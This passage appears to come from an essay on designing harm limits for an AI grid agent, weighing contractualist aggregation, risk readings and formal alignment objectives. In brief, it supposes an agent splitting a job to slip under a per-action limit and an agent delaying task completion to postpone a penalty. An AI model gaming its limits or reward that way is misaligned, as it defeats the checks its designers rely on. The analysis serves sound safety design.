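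That range is too wide to settle hard cases, because it includes both 0.1 and 0.5, which lead to opposite choices when an agent must harm either one person by 100 or ten people by 30 each. Asking about more conditions would narrow it, but people would still disagree, and their answers would still depend on the wording. In the American research by Damschroder and colleagues, the share of people who gave equal priority to conditions of different severity ranged from 12% to 43%, depending on how the researchers framed the choice.

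The British survey also can't show whether people have a fixed or a relative limit in mind, because the larger harm was always the same disorder. Kneer and Viehoff varied the larger harm. In their first experiment, 82% said that no number of people with chronic knee damage could outweigh ten deaths, but only 56% said the same about ten people with brain tumours. A relative limit predicts this drop, although some participants may have set a fixed limit between the tumour and death.

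The Dutch institute that advises on health insurance has set a numerical threshold. As Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe it, a condition has no claim on money that could save lives if it deprives a person of less than a tenth of a year of full health annually. Since death takes away the whole year, this corresponds to a ratio of about 0.1 when the alternative is saving a life. Their survey suggests that the public might support a policy of this kind, but they did not ask respondents about a threshold of one tenth, and Voorhoeve has argued elsewhere that the threshold should often be much lower.

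Public support matters to an electricity company, as it does to a health service, because people are more likely to accept decisions made on grounds they share. The surveys are fairly good evidence that most people would reject a rule that lets enough trivial harms outweigh a death, but they are not evidence for a fixed limit of 20, or any other figure, on the harm an agent may cause. To find out what people think of such a limit, researchers would have to describe an agent that causes the harm itself, and vary both what each person loses and what happens if the agent does nothing.

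## Applying the limit to risks and repeated actions

Most of the cases so far specify who will lose what. An agent working on a real grid usually knows only how likely various harms are. Suppose one way of doing a job gives each of a million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, and a death counts as a harm of 100. On average, one person will die. The chance that everybody survives is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one person dies is about 63%.

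A designer can apply a limit of 20 to this action in two ways. On the ex ante reading, the limit applies to each person's expected harm before the agent acts. That harm is 0.0001, so the action is well within the limit. It would still be within the limit if a hundred million people ran the same risk, although about a hundred of them would be expected to die.

The ex post reading applies the limit to the harm people actually suffer. If the agent may never do anything that could leave somebody with a harm above 20, it can't take this action or do much else. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) cites roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States. An agent that schedules ten million deliveries therefore has about the same 63% chance of causing a death.

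A limit of 20 also permits different things on each reading. As a limit on expected harm, it would let the agent expose someone to a one-in-five chance of death. A designer who wanted to rule that out might choose 0.001, which corresponds to a one-in-100,000 chance. That limit would still permit the million-person action, because it applies to each person's risk regardless of how many people run it.

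### Prospects and outcomes

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon discussed construction projects that will foreseeably injure someone even if the builders are careful. The injured person has a strong objection to any principle that allows such projects, and in Scanlon's view the low probability of the injury doesn't weaken that objection. But other people can object to a principle that forbids everything that might still hurt someone after reasonable precautions, because it would restrict everyone's lives too much. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* classes Scanlon's original view as ex post. Under this view, an agent has to meet a standard of care, and a harm above 20 doesn't by itself show that the agent failed to meet it.

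*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two readings as a dilemma. If people can object on the basis of actual outcomes, the risks of most public policies become hard to justify. If only expected outcomes count, contractualism may lead to much the same conclusions as adding up costs and benefits.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends the ex ante reading. In Frick's main example, as described in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. The first vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About a thousand children will die if we choose the second, so a contractualist who looks at outcomes has to choose the first.

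Frick asks what we would choose for a single child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to her and the second 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so if we choose the second vaccine, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her. If death is a harm of 100 measured from full health, a paralysed leg is a harm of 20. A limit of 20 on actual harm would therefore allow the agent to paralyse a leg in each of a million children, but forbid the second vaccine, which every child's parents would choose. This is the best argument for the ex ante reading, and Rüger reports that Scanlon has since changed his position, crediting Frick.

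*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante reading can't explain why we owe compensation to people injured by useful but risky practices. If a company justifies its agent's actions by the harm they were expected to cause, it needs some other account of what it owes the people the agent actually hurts.

### A patient the agent has not looked up

Suppose the agent knows that option A will cut off a patient but hasn't checked which of the 10,001 residents is the patient. Every resident's expected harm is then lower under option A, as it was for residents choosing a policy in advance, so an agent that compares expected harms will choose A. If it opens the customer register first, it will choose B. The patient's situation is the same in both cases, and the agent could avoid the constraint by not opening the register.

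Rüger makes this objection with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. We must let him shoot either at the last box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Those have thicker glass, which will stop the bullets but shatter and permanently disfigure the hostages inside. Disfigurement reduces a hostage's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists will spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view we should let the person in the last box die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should change what we ought to do.

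Frick has a partial answer. He discusses a vaccine that will fail for certain children, whom we could identify only with a very expensive test. He argues that we may rely on our ignorance of who they are because there are limits to what we can be expected to spend on finding out. The grid agent can easily look up the patient, so on this view it has to. This doesn't help when nobody can get the information.

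Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes a different ex ante view. If someone's fate is already settled when we act, that person has a full-strength complaint even if we can't identify them. Steuwer argues that contractualism concerns what we could justify to people, not what we are in a position to tell them. He imagines a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients with different diseases, and it will help one and harm the other. The doctor doesn't know who has which disease, so both patients have the same prospects from the doctor's perspective, but their interests still conflict.

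On this view, the agent must count the full harm to "whoever depends on equipment in that house". That seems right for the grid. But the view treats harms very differently depending on whether they are already settled or still open to chance, and software will rarely be able to tell which they are. For example, whether a power cut kills someone may depend on a battery that has already failed. Rüger also doubts that objective chances exist. If they don't, every eventual victim was certain to be harmed from the start, and Steuwer's view seems to lead back to the ex post reading.

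The ex ante reading also favours identified people over statistical ones, who we can predict will be harmed but can't identify in advance. In another of Frick's examples, a trapped miner will die unless we spend money that could instead save two lives on average, by reducing a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, because no other miner's claim to a two-percentage-point reduction in risk is as strong as a claim to escape certain death.

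If there were a thousand other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that his contractualism goes too far in this case. He would supplement it with a concern for people's well-being. Rüger replies that defenders of the ex post reading can add the same concern. Francis thinks this supplement would make the original theory unnecessary. It has to let many statistical deaths outweigh one identified death without letting headaches do so, and a principle that did this would already be an adequate account of aggregation under risk.

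### Limiting the chance that anyone is hurt

A designer might compromise, for example by forbidding any action with more than a 1% chance of leaving somebody with a harm above 20. In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) devised cases that help test this rule. As Steuwer describes them, a government must either cause Bob Johnson to lose a leg or expose each of forty million Californians to a one-in-forty-million chance of dying. The risk works differently in each case. The table adapts three of these cases, and a fourth from Steuwer, to a million people.

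| How the risk works | Chance that anyone dies | Average number of deaths | Limit of 20 on each person's expected harm | Limit of 1% on the chance of a harm above 20 to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown person has a fatal allergy | 100% | 1 | Permits | Forbids |
| A random draw kills exactly one person | 100% | 1 | Permits | Forbids |
| Everyone runs an independent risk | 63% | 1 | Permits | Forbids |
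| Either everyone dies or nobody does | 0.0001% | 1 | Permits | Permits |

(The first row treats the agent's uncertainty about who has the allergy as a risk to each person. On Steuwer's view, the limit on expected harm would forbid that action.)

Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg to prevent either the random draw or the allergic reaction, because in both cases a real person will certainly die. Some contractualists look at outcomes only when harm to somebody is guaranteed. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on trivial details. A coin toss that decides which of two people is harmed seems to guarantee harm, but the coin could in principle land on its edge and harm neither. A 1% limit avoids this problem because it treats a 99.99% chance much like a certainty.

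But it also lets the agent risk killing everyone at once. One death and a million deaths both count as "somebody was hurt", so the limit depends only on the probability that somebody is hurt. This matters for software, since one bad command can reach every home. Steuwer argues that the ex post view can't easily fix this. Treating the last row like the others requires adding up a million tiny complaints, which makes it hard to explain why the complaints of Scanlon's football viewers shouldn't be added up too.

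In *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton‐Barratt (2017) argue that people usually take more care when they can predict the number of deaths fairly accurately. The 1% limit would build that tendency into the agent.

In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo asked people about a similar choice. Toxic gas has leaked in a factory with 50 people inside. In one version, a bystander can disperse it, with a 10% chance of killing all 50, or concentrate it, killing exactly five people chosen by lottery. Participants could say that one option was required or that either was permissible. In both this case and a matching rescue case, the least popular answer was that the option with the certain result was required. So participants weren't especially averse to the option that might kill everyone. However, about half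 of the 400 participants failed an attention check, and a designer may have good reasons to be more cautious than they were.

### Norcross's headaches

Norcross uses small risks to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Beckers and colleagues set out his argument using three events:

- A: one person dies prematurely.
- B: five million people have moderate headaches.
- C: five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

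People regularly drive to a shop for headache medicine, accepting a small risk of a fatal accident to relieve a headache. This suggests that five million headaches are worse than five million people each facing a similar risk of death. Now suppose that the risk comes from a poisonous gas released in their city. Five people will die on average, which suggests that these risks are together worse than one death. If both comparisons are right, five million headaches should be worse than one death.

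Beckers and colleagues reply that people play down the risk in the driving story and exaggerate it in the gas story. People know driving from long experience, whereas the gas is new, frightening and known to them only from a description. In the model Beckers and colleagues build from this reply, a harm h with probability p counts as w(p) × h, where the function w can shrink or inflate the probability. The two stories then involve different amounts of weighted harm, so Norcross can't combine them into one chain.

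This may well explain why people find both steps convincing, but it is a weak defence of a harm limit. Someone who used the true probability and added up expected harms would also accept both steps. If a headache is a harm of 1, the headaches come to 5,000,000, the risks to 500 and the single death to 100. Distorted weights can also be dangerous, so a designer shouldn't want an agent to copy them. Beckers and colleagues cite Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and deaths increased significantly as a result.

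Norcross concludes that enough headaches are worse than one death. Someone can reject this without distorting any probabilities. On the ex ante reading, five million people each taking a small risk of death isn't worse than one person's certain death, because none of the five million has a complaint comparable to that of the person who will certainly die. On the ex post reading, five million headaches aren't worse than five million such risks, because the risks are 99% likely to kill somebody. The ex post reading seems to imply that ordinary trips to buy aspirin are wrong, so the ex ante reading is more promising.

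Francis supports the first answer with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems might cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that manufacturers should stop. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if production instead leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy every year.

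### Small risks under limited aggregation

Defenders of limited aggregation have to decide whether a small risk of death is more like a death or more like a headache. Francis compares two lotteries, each with a 99% chance of killing someone. In one, Ted holds 99 million of the 100 million tickets, and in the other, 99 million people hold one ticket each. In both cases, we can either stop the lottery or save another 99 million people from broken fingers.

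We should save Ted, because no number of broken fingers outweighs near-certain death. But if Bill were the only person in the lottery and held one ticket, his risk would be tiny and we could prevent the broken fingers instead. Francis argues that other people having tickets can't make Bill's claim stronger. If it did, we would no longer be assessing claims one at a time, which was our reason for not adding them together. So in the lottery with 99 million players, we should prevent the broken fingers, even though somebody will almost certainly die.

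Francis also rejects the standard ex ante view, because it would save one identified person rather than 800 people whom a lottery will pick out of eight million. Francis instead separates two measures that are usually combined in a claim's "strength". The severity of the harm if it happened determines whether a risk is serious enough to count. The expected harm determines how much the risk adds to the total and whether it can exclude other people's claims.

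Suppose the agent can avoid imposing the million-person risk only by making some lights flicker. With a relevance ratio of 0.1, the results are:

| How the agent assesses the risk | Flickers needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|
| Relevance test on each person's expected harm | 1 |
| Relevance test on the 63% chance that somebody dies | No number is enough |
| Francis's view | More than 2,000 |
| Total expected harm | More than 2,000 |

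In the first row, each person's expected harm of 0.0001 is less than a tenth of a flicker, so the agent ignores all one million people and risks their lives to spare one household a flicker. This result is very hard to accept. Francis's view avoids it but gives the same answer as the summed penalty. An identified patient is protected against any number of flickers, but the unknown victim of a spread-out risk is not.

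Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no version of limited aggregation can handle risk adequately. According to Francis, Horton finds it bizarre to give an identified person's life absolute priority over trivial harms and then let those harms outweigh a statistical death. Francis replies that a person who faces certain death has a powerful complaint, while nobody does when many people each face a small chance of death. This follows if only individuals can have claims, but a designer who wants the agent to protect unknown patients as firmly as known ones must reject part of Francis's reasoning.

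Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out Horton's argument in three cases. In the first, we can cure a stranger's headache by snapping our fingers, with a minute chance of killing someone else. That seems as acceptable as driving to the shop to buy someone aspirin. In the second, snapping cures a vast number of headaches but kills one random person, which defenders of limited aggregation forbid. In the third, we walk down a corridor with a vast number of buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery with as many tickets as buttons, and the person whose ticket is drawn dies. Each press seems as acceptable as the first snap, but pressing every button cures a vast number of headaches and kills one random person, as in the second case.

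A grid agent could get past a per-action limit by dividing a job into parts. The million-person action breaks a 1% limit on the chance of serious harm. But if the agent splits it into a hundred parts that each affect 10,000 people, each part has a chance of just under 1%, so the limit permits it. Together, the parts carry the same 63% chance that someone dies. The limit therefore has to cover the whole series, and the designer has to decide which actions belong to that series.

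### Harm that builds up over time and across copies

Repeated actions cause problems even when the harms are certain. A limit of 20 on each action lets an agent harm the same person by 5 on ten occasions, for a total of 50. Wu adapts an example from Quinn about a machine that gives someone electric shocks at levels from 0 to 1,000. Each level feels almost the same as the one before, and each step up earns the person $10,000. Every step looks worth taking, but if the pain at level 1,000 is bad enough, nobody should accept it for $10 million.

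A designer can deal with this by adding up the harms to each person. Anti-aggregationists have no reason to object, because one person bears all ten harms, for a total of 50. Wu suggests that the separateness of persons may require an agent to judge choices one at a time when they affect different people, but allow it to consider them together when they repeatedly affect the same person. Scanlon also considers how the effects of many acts add up in one person's life.

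Running several copies of the agent creates another gap. If ten copies each harm the same customer by 5, the customer suffers a total harm of 50, but no copy has exceeded the limit of 20, even over its whole working life.

| What the limit of 20 applies to | One agent harms a person by 5 ten times | Ten copies each harm a person by 5 once | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | Permits all ten | Permits all ten | The harm from this action |
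| Each person over time, with separate records for each copy | Permits four | Permits all ten | What it has already done to this person |
| Each person over time, across all copies | Permits four | Permits four | What every copy has already done to this person |

A limit across all copies seems the easiest to justify to the customer, who has lost 50 whether one program or ten caused it. The company also chose how many copies to run. The radiation dose limit likewise applies to a person's total dose from regulated sources, not to the dose from each source. Nozick's constraints support a limit across copies less clearly. If each copy is a separate agent, each could arguably have respected its own constraint, so a designer who relies on Nozick would have to treat the company as the agent.

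A shared limit is harder to enforce. If two copies see that a customer has already suffered 15, and each adds 5, the total reaches 25. Each copy therefore has to reserve part of the allowance before it acts. The company also needs a record of the harms to each person, which it may have no other reason to keep.

The limit also needs a time period. One flicker a day at 0.05 uses up an allowance of 20 in 400 days. Without a reset, the agent could never again do anything that made that customer's lights flicker. If the allowance resets every year, a flicker a day adds up to only 18.25 a year, so the limit would allow it for the rest of the customer's life. A designer could instead let old harms count for less as people recover from them, but would need to know which harms people recover from.

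Even if harms are added up over time, the ex ante reading can permit many deaths. If the agent takes the million-person action every day for ten years, each person's chance of dying from it rises to about 0.36%. Each person's expected harm is then 0.36, still far below the limit of 20, though about 3,600 people will have died. To prevent this, a designer would need a much lower limit for risks of death, or a separate limit on the expected number of deaths.

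### Permitted choices that leave everyone worse off

Suppose an agent has ten customers and ten possible jobs. Each job benefits a different customer by 30 and harms each of the other nine by 5. If the limit is 20 units of harm per person per action, it permits every job. But if the agent does all ten, each customer gains 30 and loses 45, ending up worse off by 15.

A rule that compared total benefits with total harms would have blocked the first job, because that job does 45 units of harm for a benefit of 30. A cumulative limit of 20 units of harm per person stops the agent after four jobs. By then, four customers have each gained 15 overall, and the other six have each lost 20 and gained nothing. The per-action limit allows some series of jobs to do more harm than this, but the six might reasonably ask why the agent stopped before their turn. An agent that planned all ten jobs together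 could see at the start that doing them all would leave nobody better off.

Limits per person can't catch every bad series, because the choices may affect different people each time. Wu's example reuses Horton's ranking of deaths, lost arms and lost fingers, except that twenty fingers are now enough to outweigh an arm. A rescuer knows that three choices are coming:

| Day | Rescuer's choice | What the rule favours |
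|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

The rescuer saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers by following the rule each day. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each. Nobody in the example is at risk twice, so a record of past harms to each person would not have helped.

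Wu thinks defenders of limited aggregation must judge either each choice by itself or the whole plan. Someone who judges each choice by itself can say that the people at risk on Wednesday give the rescuer no reason to act differently on Monday, because nothing the rescuer does on Monday affects them. Horton objects that the rule would favour the opposite result if the rescuer could make all three choices at once on Monday, and it is hard to see why spreading them over three days should matter.

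Judging the whole plan creates the reverse problem. Suppose the rescuer has a weak heart and may die after Monday. If Monday's choice is the only one, the rule requires saving the arms, but if all three choices will come, the plan requires saving the two lives. Horton finds it absurd that whom to save should depend on the rescuer's heart. Wu replies that each objection assumes the other way of judging, so anyone who settles on one way can resist the objection to it.

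A grid agent is often like the rescuer with the weak heart, because it doesn't know which jobs will arrive tomorrow. But its designer usually has records of thousands of past jobs and can check whether a rule produces results like Wu's over a typical month. That favours judging whole plans where the pattern of work is predictable. As with a divided job, the summed penalty gives the same result whether independent choices are judged separately or as a whole plan.

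## Writing the limit into an agent's objective

AI researchers have turned most of these rules into formulas that an agent can maximise. Writing a formula requires settling details that a philosophical argument can leave open, such as when a person counts as unharmed and what the agent should do when every option is bad.

### Reward formulas for side effects

In 2021, Alamdari and colleagues wrote several formulas for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Their agent does its job first, and other people or machines then act in whatever state of the world, s, it has left behind. A value function, V, gives the reward that one of them can expect from that state. The agent may not know who they are or what they want, so it works with a list of possible value functions and the probability of each, P(V). When it finishes,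 it receives its own reward plus c × F(s), where c sets how much weight other people get. F can take four forms:

| Formula | F(s) |
|---|---|
| Expected sum | P(V) × V(s), added up over the whole list |
| Worst case | The smallest V(s) on the list |
| Loss-only | P(V) × V(s), added up, but with each V(s) capped at its value in the starting state |
| Worst-off person | The smallest expected V(s) of any person, after multiplying each by that person's own weight |

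Alamdari and colleagues compared the first three in a small simulated world where several agents want to play with a doll and lose a point for every step they take to reach it. The first agent decides where to leave the doll. Under the expected sum, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case formula, it shortens the walk for whoever has furthest to go. Under the loss-only formula, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would leave another agent worse off.

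The expected sum corresponds to the summed penalty, except that it also rewards the agent for helping people. The worst-case and worst-off formulas look alike but express two ideas that Rawls distinguished. Choosing the smallest value from a list of competing guesses about what one person wants is just caution under uncertainty, while only the worst-off formula compares different people.

The worst-off formula also measures how well off people are, not how much they lose. If somebody in town is already worse off than the patient would be during an outage, cutting off the patient doesn't change the minimum, so the formula doesn't penalize the agent for it. The personal weights can also backfire. A larger weight makes a person more likely to set the minimum when the values are negative, as in the doll example, but less likely when they are positive. With positive values, a designer who raised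 the patient's weight could therefore remove the patient's protection.

The loss-only formula comes closest to the measure of harm in the grid example, since the agent earns nothing for making somebody better off than before. But Alamdari and colleagues warn that the agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to balance it. It can do this because the cap applies to each value function as a whole. If a value function describes one person, only a benefit to that person can offset the harm. If it describes a whole town, the agent can cut off the patient, improve the supply of 10,000 neighbours by 0.01 each, and receive no penalty. A per-person limit therefore needs a separate value function for each person.

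Another simulation shows how a large weight can differ from a limit. Three agents are walking to an exit, and each loses a point per step. The shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, and the second agent loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. With no weight on the second agent's losses, the first agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to go the long way too. Under a limit on the harm it causes itself, the first agent would have gone around without building the fence. Under the heavy weight, it also acted to prevent trespassing by others, much as it would under the utilitarianism of rights that Nozick rejected.

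Since the agent receives c × F(s) only when it finishes, it might avoid a bad score by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that its best policy will finish if finishing is always possible, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the designer should check that the agent isn't keeping jobs open to postpone the penalty.

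### A penalty for singling people out

Beckers and colleagues add a penalty α to the total harm when a listed group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than β. This limits how unequal the harms are, but not how large. Suppose the agent must harm either one person by 21 or a million people by 15 each, each person is listed as a group of one, and β is 20. Harming the one person triggers the penalty because the population's average harm is almost zero. Harming the million people doesn't trigger it, and wouldn't even if each harm were 90, because everybody suffers about equally. The agent therefore harms the million people if α is above 14,999,979 and the one person if it is below.

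### A floor under each person's welfare

A newer method treats each person's protection as a constraint. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They measure how well person n does, compared with a model that always tosses a coin, as

Uₙ = the average, over all decisions, of dₙ × (p − ½)

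where dₙ is how much person n prefers the first option and p is the model's probability of choosing it. In what they call harm-bounded alignment, the designer gives each person a weight, wₙ, and a floor, bₙ. The model then has to

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_N U_N, with Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person.

They prove that the best solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which each person's weight is wₙ + ηₙ. The extra weight, ηₙ, is never negative and is zero for anyone whose welfare is above their floor.

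The grid example shows why. Suppose the agent faces the same choice every night and cuts off the patient with probability p. The patient's average harm is then 100p per night, and the total for everyone else is 500(1 − p). With only the summed penalty, the agent would set p at 1. If the patient's average harm may not exceed 20, the agent sets p at 0.2. If we instead remove the limit and count the patient's harm five times (the ordinary weight of 1 plus an extra weight of 4), both options score 500, so the agent can't improve its score by moving away from 0.2.

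A floor differs from a fixed weighted sum, which enough flickers would outweigh, because the extra weight on the patient's harm rises to whatever level keeps the patient at the floor. With 100,000 flickers, the agent would have to count the patient's harm 50 times, and the solution would still be 0.2. A designer who worked out the weight of 5 once and then kept it would have an ordinary prioritarian sum, and the agent would cut off the patient every night once there were more than 10,000 flickers. Even at exactly 10,000, that sum is the same for every value of p, so the agent still needs the floor to settle on 0.2.

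The floor also applies only to the patient's average outcome, which makes it an ex ante limit. In this example, the agent cuts the power one night in five, and on those nights the patient suffers the full harm of 100. Benefits to the patient from other decisions also count towards the average and would allow more outages. A designer who wants to limit the harm of any one outage has to exclude option A before the agent starts averaging.

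Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on people's preferences between chatbot responses, using a dataset of over 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had each given at least 20 answers. When the model maximised total welfare, some of these people did worse than they would have with a coin toss. With harm-bounded alignment, nobody fell below the chosen floor, but average welfare dropped, and dropped further as the floor rose. A few people accounted for most of this loss, and removing one of them from the data would have made everyone else better off.

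This is good evidence that a designer can impose floors on thousands of people at once and measure the resulting loss. It is less useful for judging whether the floors justify that loss, because "harm" here means getting chatbot answers that one likes less than randomly chosen ones. The guarantee also covers only people's estimated preferences. The estimates assume that a person's preference is a weighted sum of 15 features, and models of this type correctly predicted about 75% of the choices held back for testing.

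The same paper helps explain what happens without a floor. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pools many people's ratings of possible answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if the training questions resemble the ones the model will face, this training has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and copying that person's choice. If all 10,001 residents rated the grid options by their own interests, the trained agent would choose option A 10,000 times out of 10,001, the same odds as in the lottery where every resident gets one ticket.

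The paper also describes a constraint based on "public spirit", which turns out to be close to the relative limit. A number g between 0 and 1 measures how far people must accept losses for the general good, and the rule allows a change only if, for every person,

(1 − g) × that person's loss ≤ g × the average gain across everyone.

If g is 10/11, nobody has to accept a loss of more than ten times the average gain. Switching from option B to option A would reduce total harm by 400, or about 0.04 per resident, so the patient would have to accept a loss of at most 0.4. As more homes flicker, the average gain approaches 0.05 and the patient's limit approaches 0.5, so the patient is safe however many homes flicker. The relative limit is also 0.5 when the relevance ratio is 0.1.

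But the average includes people the decision doesn't affect. If the company has another 990,000 customers, the average gain falls to 0.0004 and the limit to 0.004. The most the patient must accept then depends on how many customers the company has, which has no obvious moral importance. Counting only the people whose supply is at stake would avoid this.

### Formal versions of contractualism

Researchers trying to formalise contractualism have produced quite different rules. Kanwal and colleagues represent it as maximising the welfare over time of the person who fares worst, though they call their summaries of ethical theories "deliberately schematic". Their rule is closer to Rawls's worst-off rule than to Scanlon's theory, because it compares how people's lives go overall, while Scanlon's theory compares what each person would lose under one principle rather than another.

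Their framework also lets an agent save computing power by treating several people as one unit. The minimum then covers only the units the agent distinguishes. If the grid agent represents each street as a single customer, the patient has no separate unit, so even the strictest worst-off rule can't protect them.

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat contractualism as a theory of mutual benefit. They suggest that an ideal agreement would maximise the product of everyone's gains, measured from what each person would have without cooperation. This protects people who gain very little, since a factor close to zero makes the whole product small. But maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, so small gains to many people still add up.

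Suppose that skipping the maintenance would make the line fail and harm every resident by 101. Compared with that outcome, option A leaves the patient better off by 1 and everyone else by 101, while option B leaves the patient better off by 101 and everyone else by 100.95. The patient's factor is 101 times larger under B, but each other resident's factor is about 0.05% larger under A. If the lights would flicker in more than about 9,300 homes, A has the larger product and the agent cuts off the patient. If the failure would harm everyone by only 100, the patient would gain nothing from A, so A's product would be zero and the agent would choose B however many homes were affected. Such a small change in the baseline shouldn't decide whether many small harms can outweigh the patient's large one, so this formula is a poor basis for a per-person limit.

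Levine and colleagues offer a different defence of a fixed limit. Working out what everybody would agree to takes a lot of effort, so they propose that an agent should often use simpler approximations, including stored rules, and switch to a fuller method when the extra accuracy is worth the effort. A limit of 20 could be such a rule for routine jobs. On this account, the limit is justified only where it roughly matches what people would agree to, so the agent needs some way to recognise the jobs where it doesn't.

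*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* follows Scanlon's earlier theory most closely. Each affected person contributes reasons for or against an action, weighted by how strongly the action promotes or violates something that person values. The strongest single reason decides the outcome, regardless of how many reasons are on each side. In the paper's example, a household assistant knows that one partner has secretly smoked a cigarette. The assistant keeps the secret because that partner's privacy has a weight of 3 and the other partner's interest in knowing has a weight of 2.

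An agent built this way would spare the patient from any number of flickers. It would also harm a million people by 15 each to spare one person a harm of 21, which is the kind of result that led Scanlon to stop comparing only the strongest reason on each side. If two people on opposite sides have reasons of equal weight, the reasons defeat each other and the agent gets no verdict. The framework also excludes weak reasons before the comparison starts, but it uses a fixed threshold rather than a relevance ratio, so the cut-off doesn't depend on what the other side has at stake.

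### Five rules compared

The table applies five rules to four choices and shows whom the agent harms. The fixed limit is 20, and the agent minimises total harm among the options within it. The relative limit uses a relevance ratio of 0.1. Under the last rule, the agent uses the same fixed limit unless every option exceeds 20, in which case it uses the relative limit.

| Rule | 100 to one person, or 0.05 to each of 10,000 | 100 to one person, or 30 to each of ten | 21 to one person, or 15 to each of a million | 19 to one person, or 0.05 to each of 10,000 |
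|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed penalty | The one | The one | The one | The one |
| Worst-off rule | The 10,000 | The ten | The million | The 10,000 |
| Fixed limit | The 10,000 | Forbids both | The million | The one |
| Relative limit | The 10,000 | The one | The one | The 10,000 |
| Fixed limit with fallback | The 10,000 | The one | The million | The one |

The summed penalty and the worst-off rule give different answers in every column. In the last two columns, the fixed limit matches each of them once, and both times its answer seems wrong.

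The limit is too strict in the third column. To spare one person a harm of 21, the agent harms a million others by 15 each, which is more than two-thirds as much. Their complaints are serious too, and no plausible version of limited aggregation would let one slightly stronger complaint outweigh a million of them. The limit is too lax in the fourth column, as in the case of the patient with a backup battery, because it permits a harm 380 times as large as a flicker.

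Moving the limit doesn't solve this, because it would have to be at least 21 to permit the harm of 21 and below 19 to forbid the harm of 19. The exception is a limit so low that both options in the third column exceed it. With a limit of 10 and the relative limit as a fallback, the agent matches the relative limit in all four columns. But the same problems then appear with smaller harms. The agent would harm a million people by 9 each to spare one person a harm of 11, and it would harm one person by 9 to spare 10,000 people a flicker.

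A designer can fix the laxness by applying the relative limit below 20 as well, so that a harm has to pass both tests. The agent then spares the person facing 19, but in every job it needs to know what the people on the other side stand to lose, information that a fixed limit was supposed to make unnecessary. The strictness is harder to fix, because the agent would have to be allowed to exceed 20, and a company could no longer promise its customers that the agent won't.

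### Choosing the baseline

A harm limit means little unless the designer specifies the baseline against which each person's outcome is compared. Harm-bounded alignment uses a coin toss as the baseline, so a floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than they would under a coin toss. If the grid agent faces the same choice every night, this floor prevents it from cutting off the patient more than half the time. The other residents have the same guarantee, so the agent also cannot cause flickers more than half the time. It therefore has to cut off the patient exactly half the time, as if it were following Taurek's coin toss.

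The public-spirit constraint compares how people would fare after a change with how they fare under the existing arrangement, so it protects whichever side the company already favours. If the company currently causes flickers, the constraint protects the patient from a switch to outages. If the company currently cuts off the patient, switching to flickers would raise total harm. The average gain would then be negative, and the constraint would let any resident who now avoids flickers block the change.

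Beckers and colleagues instead compare people with a default, a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. In their version of the organ case, the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, so killing the healthy man harms him, while leaving the five patients to die harms nobody. Even an agent that simply minimizes total harm would then spare him. The default plays the same role here as Foot's distinction between killing and letting die, and a designer who adopts it may not notice that they have taken a side on whether that distinction matters.

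If harm is measured against a default of doing nothing, doctors harm patients only when they leave them worse off than they would have been without treatment. Beckers and colleagues point out that a doctor who never treats anyone would then harm nobody. In the grid example, an agent with this default could let an old line fail and record no harm.

Their own definition measures harm from the default or from the outcome of the alternative, whichever is lower. In their example, a waiter can expect a tip of $20 but the customer has only $5, so a tip of $5 does the waiter no harm and a tip of $1 does a harm of $4. Harms that the agent could not have avoided therefore don't count toward a limit. If the maintenance can't be skipped and both ways of doing it would cut off the same patient, neither way harms the patient, and a limit of 20 permits both.

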